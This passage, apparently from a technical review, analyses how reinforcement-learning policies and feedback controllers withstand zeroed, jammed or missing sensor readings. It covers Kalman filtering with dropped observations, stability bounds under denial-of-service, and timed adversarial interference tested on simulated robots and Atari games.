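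Other guarantees limit the total perturbation over a whole run. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, compute the lowest performance that a policy can have if

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_p^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \epsilon.$$

Their experiments use budgets between 0 and 1, so zeroing a reading of 1.5 once would exceed the whole budget. They also describe an earlier method by Mu and colleagues (2024) that uses the $l_0$ norm, which counts how many numbers change, regardless of how much they change. A limit of this kind suits pulsed attacks much better, because five zero-outs of a four-number observation change at most 20 numbers, no matter how large the readings were.

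Covering a zero-out requires a large $\epsilon$. If the true distance is 1.5 metres, the allowed error must also be 1.5 metres, so the false reading can be anything from 0 to 3 metres, which is more than the sensor's whole range. A policy that has to perform well whatever the sensor reports can't use the sensor. Schott and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the policy chooses every action with equal probability. This problem arises because the model allows a large error at every step, while a pulsed attack leaves most readings intact.

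A single error limit for every reading in an observation also fails to account for large differences in how much each reading affects the policy. Chen and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one of its 11 readings at a time. The average return was 3,548 with no error and 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, but the same error in the torso's rate of rotation cut it to 415. The size of the error caused by a zero-out also depends on the reading. A standing Hopper's torso is more than a metre off the ground and almost vertical, so zeroing the height causes a much larger error than zeroing the angle.

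Chen and colleagues propose a separate limit for each reading, which changes with the robot's state. They set the limits to keep the loss of return close to a chosen tolerance. These limits describe small errors more realistically, but they don't solve the problem of zero-outs, because a zero-out that does serious damage would probably fall outside them by design.

### Modelled zeros and measured outputs

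In the 2020 paper, Yang and colleagues justify the zero-out by stating that off-the-shelf hardware can "affect the entire sensor networks". They cite the study of car sensors by Yan and colleagues, and the 2021 paper repeats the claim with the same citation.

The cited study doesn't support it. Yan and colleagues attacked each type of sensor separately, and they explain that each attack needs different equipment because the sensors work on different physical principles. None of their tests disabled a whole network of sensors, and zero was only one of the outputs they recorded.

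The study shows that an attacker can interrupt individual sensors, which is enough to justify studying interruptions. A complete zero-out is also plausible in some robots. In one of the 2020 simulations, a small car steers using a single camera image, so losing the camera removes all its input. In another, a robot arm receives 33 numbers describing its position, rotation and speed. An attacker could probably zero all of them more easily through a shared data link, or through software that fills gaps with zeros, than by attacking each sensor.

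The jammed ultrasonic sensors, which reported either zero or maximum distance, show how much the choice of replacement matters. Yan and colleagues give 2 metres as the farthest that a car's ultrasonic sensor is expected to detect an obstacle. If the software records "nothing detected" as 2 metres, the two outputs produce these errors:

| True distance | Error with "zero distance" | Error with "maximum distance" |
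|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m | −1.9 m | +0.1 m |
| 1.5 m | −1.5 m | +0.5 m |
| 0.3 m | −0.3 m | +1.7 m |

("Zero distance" covered anything within 10 centimetres, so the errors in the middle column could be up to 10 centimetres smaller.)

As the robot approaches the obstacle, the error from a zero-out shrinks, while the error from a maximum reading grows. The jammed Tesla's sensors were probably reporting maximum distance, and the car drove into the obstacle. A simulation that used zeros instead would make the car stop.

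Treating an interrupted motion sensor reading as zero can understate the error. An accelerometer at rest measures 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) on its vertical axis, so replacing that reading with zero adds an error of −1 g. One of the chips that Erba and colleagues suspended reported about 14 g, an error of roughly +13 g.

For cameras, Yang and colleagues ran a white-out test in 2021, setting every number in the observation to its maximum. Controllers trained with white-outs earned an average reward 12.3% lower than those trained with black-outs. This moderate difference suggests that results for zeroed observations don't carry over exactly to a saturated camera.

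### What a zero means to the controller

Zeros can mean contact, a clear path or, if they come from a camera, darkness. Zeros on every axis of an accelerometer mean the robot is in free fall, which could lead a drone's software to react violently.

The meaning changes again if the software normalises its readings, as it often does before passing them to a neural network. A common method subtracts the average reading $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ (a measure of how much readings usually vary):

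$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the average distance is 1.2 metres and the standard deviation is 0.4. If the sensor reports zero, the network receives $(0 - 1.2)/0.4 = -3$ after normalisation, an unusually low value that may be unlike anything in its training. If the zero replaces the reading after normalisation, the network receives 0, which corresponds to an ordinary distance of 1.2 metres. With the trolley at 1.5 metres, the error is −1.5 metres in the first case and −0.3 metres in the second. Two experiments described as "zero-out" attacks could therefore test very different things.

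Even a controller designed to handle zero-outs can't always identify one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a single reading is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and an interruption turns 20% of the 1s into 0s. The controller then receives a true 0 in 50% of steps and a false 0 in 10%, so one in six of the zeros it receives is false. The true and false zeros are identical, so the researchers supply an interference label during training to distinguish them.

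### Independent and bursty interruptions

The formulas also need a rule for deciding when the label is 1. In most of their 2021 experiments, Yang and colleagues chose the label at each step independently of the others, with a probability of interruption between 0 and 50%.

If a network receives the last $k$ frames together and each is blank with probability $p$, the chance that its input contains at least one blank is

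$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With four frames per input and a 20% chance of interruption, the chance that at least one frame is blank is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. The controllers for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, received ten frames at a time, so for them the chance is 89%. With four frames, all of them are blank in only 0.16% of inputs, so the network nearly always receives at least one true frame.

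Real interruptions are unlikely to be independent from one step to the next. A jammer that is on now will probably still be on a tenth of a second later, and a dazzled camera takes time to recover. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an additional test with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends on the current one. An interruption continued with probability 0.55, and a new one started with probability 0.05. If $p$ is the long-run share of interrupted steps, then

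$$p = 0.55\,p + 0.05\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 0.1$. The average length of a burst is $1/(1-0.55)$, or about 2.2 steps. Independent interruptions at the same 10% rate also form bursts by chance, but these average $1/(1-0.1)$, or about 1.1 steps.

| At 10% of steps interrupted | Independent | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a burst | 1.1 steps | 2.2 steps |
| Bursts per 1,000 steps | 90 | 45 |
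| Four-frame inputs with at least one blank | 34% | 23% |
| Four-frame inputs that are entirely blank | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The Markov chain leaves more inputs intact than independent interruptions do, but it makes entirely blank inputs about 166 times as common. At ten steps a second, the network would receive an entirely blank input every six seconds on average, instead of every 17 minutes.

Long bursts also matter to a controller with a filter, such as the delivery robot's, because it handles one zero much better than five in a row. Under the Markov chain, a burst of at least five steps begins about every 24 seconds. With independent interruptions, one begins about every three hours, so a short test would probably not include one.

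An attacker who can observe the robot can choose when to interrupt its readings. Lin and colleagues' limit $\Gamma$ allows for this, since the attacker can use the permitted interruptions at any steps. The 2020 experiments by Yang and colleagues included a comparison attack with random timing and at most 40 interruptions per run. Such a limit is hard to compare with a probability unless the length of the run is known, because 40 interruptions are 20% of a 200-step run but 4% of a 1,000-step run.

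The timing of interruptions can matter even when the attacker knows nothing about the robot's current state. *Denial of Service Attacks on Control Systems with Packet Loss* (Casbolt, Esnaola and Jones, 2019) studies random attacks on a control system whose operator monitors the average number of lost messages. It gives an example where an attack whose loss probability changes over time does more damage than an independent one under the same detection constraint. The attack blocks commands on the way to the motors, so the result doesn't transfer directly to sensor readings. But in both cases, an average doesn't distinguish ten interruptions spread over a minute from ten in a row.

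## What can be proved about estimation and control when readings are missing

The harm from ten interruptions in a row depends largely on what the controller does during them. For some kinds of system, control theorists can calculate how many lost readings a robot can tolerate. Most of their results come from research on unreliable networks, where a reading either arrives intact or doesn't arrive at all. A zero-out attack is a harder case when the zero looks like a real reading.

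### A missing reading and a false zero

The Kalman filter updates its state estimate in two stages. It predicts the new state from the previous estimate and the last action, then uses the new reading to correct the prediction. When the state is a single number, the two stages are

$$\hat{s}^-_t = a\,\hat{s}_{t-1} + b\,u_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{s}_t = \hat{s}^-_t + K_t\,(o_t - \hat{s}^-_t).$$

Here $\hat{s}^-_t$ is the prediction, $u$ is the action, and $b$ is the size of the action's effect. The factor $a$ describes how the state changes in one step with no action. The gain $K_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the filter moves from its prediction towards the reading.

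The filter also calculates how uncertain its estimate is, as a variance $P_t$:

$$P^-_t = a^2 P_{t-1} + q, \qquad K_t = \frac{P^-_t}{P^-_t + r}, \qquad P_t = (1-K_t)\,P^-_t$$

Random disturbances add a variance of $q$ at each step, and $r$ is the variance of the sensor's noise. The reading $o_t$ doesn't appear in any of these three formulas, so a wildly false reading reduces the calculated uncertainty as much as a true one.

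Suppose the true value stays at 10, and the gain has settled at 0.5 when an attacker zeroes three readings. The table uses $a = 1$, $r = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, and leaves out the noise in the true readings.

| Reading | Estimate if the filter accepts the zeros | Estimate if it skips the correction | Variance if it skips the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 10 | 2.0 |
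| 10 | 5.6 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 10 | 0.51 |

If the filter treats the zeros as real readings, its calculated variance stays at 0.5, which implies a typical error of about 0.7, but the actual error reaches 8.75. If it skips the correction, the estimate stays at 10 and the variance grows. The larger variance raises the gain for the first true reading to 0.71, so the filter relies more on new data after a gap.

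Prediction also works better than a frozen reading when the robot is moving. The delivery robot that approached the trolley at 0.5 metres a second had an error of 25 centimetres after five frozen steps. A filter that predicts would subtract 5 centimetres from the estimated distance at each step. If its speed estimate were 10% too low, the error after five steps would be 2.5 centimetres.

A filter can compare each reading with its prediction and reject those that are too far off. In the example, the first zero is about seven standard deviations from the expected reading, so even a loose check would catch it. But if the filter has already accepted three zeros, the first true reading is about six standard deviations from its prediction, and a check that started then would reject that reading.

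If the controller can tell that a reading is missing, it doesn't matter what arrives in its place. In *An LQG Optimal Linear Controller for Control Systems with Packet Losses*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues model a lost reading as pure noise and point out that the best estimator ignores it. Zeros, maximum values and random numbers therefore have the same effect when the controller ignores them, although they do very different damage if it accepts them. This assumes that the software keeps predicting when the data stop, which Erba and colleagues' simulated autopilot did not do.

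### How many readings have to arrive

A filter can't skip corrections forever, because its uncertainty keeps growing. Sinopoli, Poolla and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, studied a filter whose readings arrive at random. Mo and Sinopoli (2011) summarise the result in a later paper with the same title. If the network loses each reading independently with the same probability, the Kalman filter is still the best estimator, but its error diverges when the arrival probability is below a critical value.

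For a state that is a single number, with $a$ greater than 1, the critical value is

$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

The formula is easiest to derive for a perfect sensor, where one reading removes all the uncertainty. Each lost reading multiplies the variance by $a^2$, so a run of $k$ losses multiplies it by $a^{2k}$. If readings arrive with probability $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^k$. Its contribution to the average variance is therefore proportional to $\big((1-p)\,a^2\big)^k$. These contributions have a finite sum only if $(1-p)\,a^2 < 1$, which means $p > 1 - 1/a^2$.

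With $a = 1.2$, an uncorrected error grows by 20% at each step. The critical arrival rate is $1 - 1/1.44$, so about 31% of readings must arrive to keep the average variance bounded. As the arrival rate falls toward this threshold, the average variance rises slowly at first and then very fast. With a perfect sensor, it is about 1.8 times $q$ when half the readings arrive, 10 times $q$ at 35%, and more than 100 times $q$ at 31%. At 30%, it grows without bound.

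Many robots have no threshold of this kind. If the delivery robot misjudges its distance to the trolley by 5 centimetres, the error doesn't grow on its own, so $a = 1$ and $p_c = 0$. The threshold matters for machines that are unstable without constant control, such as a balancing robot or a hovering drone.

The percentage of readings that must arrive also depends on how often the sensor takes them. Suppose a drone's error doubles every second when nothing corrects it. At 10 readings a second, $a$ is about 1.07 and 13% must arrive, compared with only about 0.35% at 400 readings a second. Both are roughly 1.3 or 1.4 readings a second, so a fast sensor can lose a much larger share of its readings, at least when the losses are independent.

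When the state consists of several numbers, each with its own growth factor, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues give a range for the critical value. The lower end uses only the largest factor, and the upper end uses the product of all the factors above 1. With factors of 1.2 and 1.1, the range is 31% to 43%. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, proved that taking readings at slightly randomised times makes the critical value depend only on the largest factor, so in this example it is 31%.

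All of these thresholds concern the average error. If only 25% of readings arrive and $a = 1.2$, rare, long gaps make the average error variance grow without limit, even though the filter has received at least one of the last ten readings about 94% of the time. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) instead calculates the probability that the error variance stays below a chosen limit. That seems more useful for a robot, which may crash the first time its error gets too large.

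### Random losses and chosen ones

These thresholds assume independent losses, not ones timed by an attacker. Suppose half of all readings arrive and $a = 1.2$. Twenty losses in a row would turn an error of 1 centimetre into one of 38 centimetres. If the losses are independent and the sensor takes ten readings a second, a run that long happens about once every 58 hours. An attacker who can block half the readings in a minute could produce such a run immediately.

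Heavier losses can also be less harmful if they follow a regular pattern. If exactly every tenth reading arrives, an error grows about sixfold before the next reading corrects it. If each reading instead arrives with a probability of 10%, the average error variance grows without limit. Both cases lose 90% of readings on average, but random losses have no limit on how long a gap can last.

A third paper called *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) extended the analysis to bursts of missing readings. But a model of random bursts still assumes that the attacker follows fixed probabilities. In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, De Persis and Tesi (2013) argue that no random model captures an intelligent attacker. They allow any attack strategy and limit only how much of the time the attacker can interrupt communication.

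### Limits on frequency and duration

The full version of this idea appears in De Persis and Tesi's *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service* (2015). In any period of $\ell$ seconds, let $N$ be the number of interruptions that begin and $D$ their total duration. The attacker can choose any pattern that satisfies

$$N \le \eta + \frac{\ell}{\tau_D}, \qquad D \le \kappa + \frac{\ell}{T}.$$

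The constant $\tau_D$ is the average time between the starts of interruptions, and $1/T$ is the share of time they may take up in the long run. Over a short period, the attacker may also begin $\eta$ extra interruptions and use $\kappa$ extra seconds of interruption. Without $\kappa$, even a brief interruption would break the limit, because it takes up 100% of the time while it lasts.

Suppose $\tau_D = 5$ seconds, $\eta = 2$, $T = 10$ and $\kappa = 1$ second. In any ten seconds, the attacker may begin up to four interruptions that last at most two seconds in total. Over a minute, the limits are 14 interruptions and seven seconds. The longest single interruption is $\kappa T/(T-1)$, or about 1.1 seconds.

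The theorem covers linear systems, in which changes in the state are proportional to the state and the action. The controller multiplies the last state reading it received by a fixed gain. During an interruption, readings can't reach the controller and commands can't reach the motors, so the motors hold the last command. The system remains stable if

$$\frac{\Delta_*}{\tau_D} + \frac{1}{T} < \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1 + \omega_2}.$$

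"Stable" here means that the distance from the target stays within a limit set by the starting point and the disturbances, and shrinks to zero if there are no disturbances.

The left side is the share of time the system spends without fresh data. The interruptions themselves take up $1/T$ of the time, and there is a delay after each one. If an interruption ends just after a failed attempt to send a reading, the controller has to wait for the next attempt. $\Delta_*$ is the longest such wait. At ten readings a second it is 0.1 seconds, so if interruptions start every two seconds on average, the waiting takes up at most 5% of the time.

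The right side of the condition comes from a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target. The function shrinks at a rate of at least $\omega_1$ while fresh data arrive and grows at a rate of at most $\omega_2$ while they don't. If $f$ is the share of time without fresh data, the function shrinks overall when $\omega_2 f < \omega_1(1-f)$, and solving for $f$ gives the right side.

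Because of the waiting term, many short pulses can be worse than a few long ones of the same total length. Suppose an attacker can interrupt a sensor for a total of one second out of every 20, and the sensor takes ten readings a second. A single one-second pulse blocks about ten readings, and the left side of the condition is 0.055. Twenty pulses of 0.05 seconds can block 20 readings if each coincides with a reading, and the left side is 0.15. De Persis and Tesi made the same comparison in 2013 and reached the same conclusion.

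A long run of lost readings is still usually worse than the same number of scattered losses, but well-timed pulses destroy more readings than continuous jamming of the same total duration.

De Persis and Tesi work through an example with two state variables, in which an uncorrected error grows at least 2.7-fold every second. With a standard choice of gain, $\omega_1$ is about 0.5 and $\omega_2$ about 15. The right side is then 0.0321, so the theorem guarantees stability only if the system lacks fresh data for less than about 3% of the time. A different gain raises this limit to almost 10%. With the original gain, sending readings more than twice as often raises it to about 5%.

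These guarantees are very conservative. In a simulation with the second gain, the system remained stable even though interruptions took up about 42% of the time. De Persis and Tesi say the gap arises because their estimate of how fast the error can grow is loose, and because the theorem has to cover every pattern of interruptions within the limits, including patterns much worse than the random one they simulated.

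The constants $\eta$ and $\kappa$ don't appear in the condition, so the system remains stable however large they are, but they do affect how far it can stray. In the example with the standard gain, each additional second in $\kappa$ multiplies the guaranteed limit on the effect of the starting error by about 2,500. The real effect is presumably much smaller, but a robot in a corridor would hit the wall long before straying as far as that limit allows. To prevent collisions, an engineer needs a bound on this distance as well as a proof of stability.

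When disturbances act on an unstable system, no schedule of readings can keep it under control if interruptions can last arbitrarily long. Without disturbances, the system can remain stable even if interruptions keep getting longer, provided they take up a small enough share of the total time, because the state is closer to the target each time one begins.

The theorem does not determine the attacker's limits. De Persis and Tesi suggest that defences such as filtering and spread-spectrum transmission (spreading a signal over many frequencies) limit how often jamming succeeds. That is reasonable for a radio link, but for a camera or an ultrasonic sensor, an engineer would have to measure how often and for how long an attacker can interrupt it.

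### When the controller can't tell that data are missing

In De Persis and Tesi's model, a missing message leaves the old command in place, and no false reading enters the controller's calculation. The theorem applies even if the controller doesn't detect the interruption, because a system that sends readings at fixed intervals meets the conditions if the intervals are short enough. But the theorem does not cover a zero-out that the controller accepts as a real reading.

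Detecting the interruption helps. If the receiver acknowledges each message, the sender can retry more often when no acknowledgement arrives. In the example with interruptions every two seconds, trying 100 times a second instead of ten would reduce the share of time spent waiting from 5% to 0.5%. A radio can do this easily, but a camera with a fixed frame rate can't.

Acknowledgements are even more valuable for commands. If the controller doesn't know whether the motors received its last command, it can't predict the robot's motion accurately, and the larger the command, the larger the uncertainty. Sinopoli and colleagues calculated the cost of this for a sensor that measures the whole state exactly. If each link delivers a message with probability $p$, a single-number system without acknowledgements can remain stable only if

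$$p > \frac{2a^2 - 2}{2a^2 - 1}.$$

For $a = 1.2$, each link must deliver 47% of its messages, compared with 31% when the motors acknowledge the commands. The problem could affect a warehouse vehicle whose commands and readings share a radio link, but it doesn't arise when an attacker jams only the sensors of a robot whose controller is wired to its motors.

### Setting the command to zero or holding it

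When a command fails to arrive, the motors can apply zero input or hold the last command. In *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, Schenato compared the two and found that neither is always better, although holding seems more sensible because the right command now is probably close to the previous one.

Suppose the state is 1, the target is 0 and $a = 1.2$. A command of −1.2 brings the state exactly to the target. If the next two commands are lost and the motors apply zero, the state stays at 0. If the motors hold −1.2 instead, the state goes to −1.2 and then to −2.64. Because holding can cause this overshoot, a controller whose motors hold their last command has to use a smaller gain.

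Schenato measured performance as the sum of the squared distance from the target over time, plus a penalty for large commands. With no penalty, applying zero when a command is lost is better than holding the last command at every loss rate. If half the commands are lost and each strategy uses its best gain, the sum is about 3.6 for applying zero and 8.2 for holding. With a large enough penalty and few losses, holding is better because the best commands are then small and change slowly. Applying zero is still better when losses are frequent. Both strategies keep the single-number system stable up to the same loss rate, $1/a^2$, which is 69% for $a = 1.2$.

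In this model, zero is also the right command once the system reaches its target. A hovering drone, however, needs constant thrust and would fall if a zero command cut its motors, so its designers would have to define "zero" as the thrust needed to hover.

Schenato's paper is about lost commands, but its mathematics also covers one kind of zero-out. If a controller has no memory and multiplies the current reading by a fixed gain, a false zero produces a command of zero. With $a = 1.2$ and the right gain, the system remains stable if independent interruptions zero fewer than 69% of its readings, even if the controller never detects an interruption. In the case without a penalty, the best gain is $-a$ whatever the loss rate, so it can be chosen without knowing how often interruptions happen.

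This works only because a reading of zero means "on target", as it does for a balanced pole. It would fail for a range sensor whose zero means contact with an obstacle. A Kalman filter protects the robot against missing readings that it can identify, but adding one that accepts the false zeros as real could make things worse, because each one would then affect later commands too.

### Predicting through a gap

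Both strategies leave the motors with a fixed command until communication returns. In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, Feng and Tesi (2016) placed the controller beside the motors, so that an attacker can interrupt the readings but not the commands. The controller resets its model of the system to each reading that arrives. During an interruption, it runs the model forward and calculates new commands from the predicted state.

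With this design, the condition for stability becomes

$$\frac{\Delta}{\tau_D} + \frac{1}{T} < 1,$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between readings. The right side was 0.0321 for the controller that holds its commands. No controller can guarantee more than this, because once the left side reaches 1, the limits allow an attacker to block every reading. For example, a very short pulse at the moment of each reading takes up almost no time but gives $\tau_D = \Delta$, so the first term alone is 1.

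The proof depends on the longest possible gap between successful readings, which is at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \eta\Delta}{1 - 1/T - \Delta/\tau_D} + \Delta.$$

With the constants from the earlier example and ten readings a second, the longest gap is about 1.5 seconds. The prediction error can grow during that time until the next reading resets it. As the share of time without data approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the gap can become extremely long.

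Feng and Tesi tested the design on the same two-variable system. Over 50 seconds, 52 random interruptions took up 38.8 seconds and blocked about 80% of the readings. The predicting controller remained stable, while the one that held its commands did not.

When a controller can't be next to the motors, it can send them a series of predicted commands in each message, as in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (Feng and Tesi, 2017). The motors store the commands in a buffer and work through them during an interruption. If the commands run out, the motors hold the last one. For the pattern of interruptions tested, the theory requires a buffer of about 50 commands, or five seconds, but five commands were enough in the simulation.

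The table compares the results for the two-variable system.

| Controller | Guaranteed stable | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its commands, standard gain | Without fresh data for less than about 3% of the time | Stable up to about 40% of transmissions lost |
| Holds its commands, second gain | Less than about 10% | Stable with interruptions 42% of the time |
| Predicts, beside the motors | Less than 100% | Stable with about 80% of transmissions lost |
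| Predicts remotely, buffer of 5 commands | No guarantee for this test | Stable with about 70% lost |
| Remote, no buffered predictions | No guarantee for this test | Unstable with about 70% lost |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the simulations used different patterns of interruptions and amounts of noise. But the difference between holding and predicting is large, and Feng and Tesi compared those two controllers under the same interruptions in 2016. Most mobile robots and drones carry their controllers on board, so they already have the arrangement that performed best.

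Prediction also has a weakness, because a small error in the last reading before a gap grows until the next reading arrives. In the 2017 test, the longest gap within the attacker's limits was about five seconds. For a gap that long, the formula from the 2016 paper allows a prediction error more than 3,000 times the size of the noise and disturbances. The simulated errors were far smaller, but Feng and Tesi found that more noise clearly worsened control during interruptions.

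The model inside the controller also matched the simulated system exactly, apart from noise and disturbances. A real robot's wheels slip and its battery runs down, so the controller's predictions would get worse faster than in the simulation.

A controller that resets its model to each new reading is also more vulnerable than a Kalman filter during a zero-out, because a false zero accepted as real immediately sets the whole state estimate to zero. It recovers faster afterwards, because the next true reading corrects the estimate completely, whereas the Kalman filter in the first example was still recovering after three.

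### Several sensors

The frequency and duration limits treat all sensor data as a single stream, but an attacker may reach only some of the sensors. *Characterization of full-scale denial-of-service* (Basu and Kar, 2023) separates interruptions that block some sensors from "full-scale" ones, which block every sensor at once or cut the link to the motors. When only some sensors are blocked, the paper's controller switches to a working sensor. The frequency and duration limits then apply to the full-scale interruptions.

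How much redundant sensors help depends on whether their interruptions overlap. Suppose either of two sensors is enough to control a robot, and an attacker can interrupt each one 30% of the time. If the interruptions are independent, both sensors are out 9% of the time. An attacker who synchronises them can raise that to 30%.

An attacker who blocked the sensors alternately would never cause a full-scale interruption, but would force the controller to keep switching. Stability requires the set of blocked sensors to change infrequently enough, so Basu and Kar also limit how often it can change.

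The controller stops using a sensor when its output falls below a small threshold and another sensor's output is above it. This rule would catch many zero-outs. It would also exclude a working sensor whose true reading is close to zero, which does little harm if the other sensor is reliable. The rule would miss a jammed sensor that reports its maximum value.

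## Simulations that choose when to interrupt a learned controller

Neural-network policies rarely come with the stability guarantees available for linear systems, which cover every pattern of interruptions within the attacker's limits. Researchers therefore look for the worst moments to interrupt a policy by simulating a task many times while a program decides at each step whether to interfere.

### Why some moments matter more than others

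Lin and colleagues explain the idea with Pong, a video game in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. While the ball is far away, a wrong move does no harm because the player has time to correct it, but just before the ball arrives, one wrong move can lose the point. In their example, interfering at step 25 doesn't affect the score, but interfering at step 84 makes the policy move the paddle down instead of up, and the paddle eventually misses the ball.

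To find these moments automatically, they measure how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t,a) - \min_a \pi(s_t,a)$$

Here $\pi(s_t,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$. The score is close to 0 if all the actions are about equally good and close to 1 if one is essential. The program interferes only when the score reaches a threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer interventions.

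A DQN outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so Lin and colleagues give each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. Suppose the delivery robot can go straight, steer left or stop. In an empty corridor, the Q-values might be 5.0, 4.9 and 4.9, which gives a score of 0.03. At the top of a staircase, they might be 0, 3 and 5, which gives a score of 0.87.

The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the corridor's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.36, although the corridor would be just as safe. A threshold that works for one task may therefore pick out the wrong moments in another.

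Lin and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games, using policies trained with DQN and with A3C, which trains a network to output action probabilities directly. They varied the threshold and recorded the return at each rate of interference. On average, interfering at a quarter of the steps did as much damage as interfering at every step. The A3C policies were more resistant than the DQN policies in most of the games, but not in Pong.

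In these tests, the researchers made tiny changes to each image, calculated to make the network choose its least preferred action. They aimed for changes smaller than 0.007 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. None of the tests used zero-outs, which would change a white pixel by 1.

This difference affects the timing as well as the size of the error. The score compares the best action with the worst, which makes sense for an attacker who can force the worst one, but a zero-out doesn't force any particular action. If the network chooses "stop" when given a blank image, blanking the delivery robot's camera at the staircase does no harm. The score measures how much the choice of action matters at a given moment, but not whether a zero would change the robot's action.

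In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues steered policies towards situations they had chosen in advance. In three of the five games, they succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. The other two games have several enemies that move at random, which made the future harder to predict. This method needs a specific false image at every step, but an attacker may not always need that much control. Erba and colleagues trained a program that pulled a simulated drone off course just by switching interruptions on and off.

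### A retest with mixed results

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Lin and colleagues' timing method with a simpler one that alters every frame. It tested them on four policies, trained by different methods, that played the Atari game Breakout. Without interference, the policies scored between 356 and 427 points.

| Attacker's knowledge | Score when every frame is altered | Score with timed interference |
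|---|---|---|
| Full access to the policy | 34 to 41 | 44 to 58 |
| No access to the policy | 118 to 130 | 68 to 70 |

When the attacker had full access to the policy, timed interference did a little less damage, which He and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of locating critical moments and choosing a threshold. Without access, the attacker has to prepare the changes on a substitute policy and hope that they also work on the real one. Timed interference did more damage in this setting.

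The second result is odd, because an attacker who alters every frame also alters the critical ones. This may be because the two methods compute their changes differently, as their original versions did. If so, the retest doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Neither method did much damage to policies trained against altered images.

### Timed interference with three simulated robots

In 2020, Yang and colleagues brought this approach to robot tasks and added zero-outs. They used three simulated tasks:

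- **Reacher:** An arm with two joints earns 0.1 for each step that its hand is in a target area.
- **Banana Collector:** A vehicle earns 1 for each yellow banana it picks up and loses 1 for each blue one.
- **Donkey Car:** A small car steers along a track, with a reward for keeping to the track at speed.

They trained a DQN policy and an A3C policy for each task, then interfered with the observations using zero-outs, Gaussian noise and crafted noise. They compared four ways of choosing when to interfere. The simplest was to pick at most 40 steps at random in each run, and another used Lin and colleagues' score.

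The third method is white-box and comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions with feedback along the way. Weighted majority, a standard algorithm in this field, combines advice from several "experts" and gives less weight to those whose advice turns out badly. Yang and colleagues treat each of the robot's actions as an expert. At every step, their program reads the policy's Q-values, updates the weights, and uses them in a modified version of Lin and colleagues' score.

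In the fourth method, which is black-box, a second policy learns when to interfere by watching the robot's states, actions and rewards, without access to the robot's internal parameters. The second policy's reward rises as the robot's falls. It learns by trying random variations of its parameters and moving towards those that worked best. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained an attacker on the negated reward, but their attacker made small changes to the observations and didn't choose when to apply them.

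The table gives the average return for each combination.

| Task and policy | No interference | Random timing | Lin and colleagues' score | White-box method | Black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, DQN | 30.2 ± 2.1 | 22.8 ± 0.4 | 5.2 ± 1.2 | 4.2 ± 1.0 | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
| Reacher, A3C | 30.1 ± 3.6 | 23.2 ± 0.5 | 5.6 ± 1.3 | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 5.2 ± 1.0 |
| Banana Collector, DQN | 12.1 ± 2.1 | 10.8 ± 2.8 | 6.9 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 2.3 | 7.4 ± 1.9 |
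| Banana Collector, A3C | 12.1 ± 1.6 | 9.6 ± 1.7 | 5.2 ± 1.3 | 3.4 ± 1.1 | 5.3 ± 1.4 |
| Donkey Car, DQN | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.2 |
| Donkey Car, A3C | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.3 |

For the robot arm with a DQN policy, the return fell from 30.2 to 22.8 with random timing and to 4.2 with the white-box method. Across all six rows, random timing cut the return by 11% to 33%, and the white-box method cut it by 72% to 89%.

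The black-box method did no better than the older score overall. It had the lower return in only one row (5.2 against 5.6), and that gap is smaller than the spread in the results. Part of the reason may be that Yang and colleagues define the attacker's reward as the negative absolute value of the robot's reward. In Banana Collector, the attacker then loses as much reward when the vehicle picks up a blue banana as when it picks up a yellow one. An attacker with that reward learns to make the vehicle pick up nothing, even though making it pick up blue bananas would do more damage.

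### Problems with the comparison

Each return under attack is an average over 30 runs, ten with each of three types of noise, so the table doesn't show the effect of zero-outs alone. For the arm, we can calculate an upper limit on the average return with zero-outs. The arm earns 0.1 for each step in the target area and nothing otherwise, so its return can't be negative. Its average return under the white-box method was 4.2, so the averages for the three noise types add up to 3 × 4.2, or 12.6. The average with zero-outs was therefore at most 12.6, less than half of the undisturbed return.

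The true figure is probably much lower. If "± 1.0", which Yang and colleagues don't define, is the standard deviation over all 30 runs, the average with zero-outs must have been between about 2.8 and 5.6. Both calculations also assume that the program used zeros, although the printed algorithm only shuffles the observation. With random timing, the first calculation gives only a wide range for the average with zero-outs, which could be anywhere from 8 to 30.

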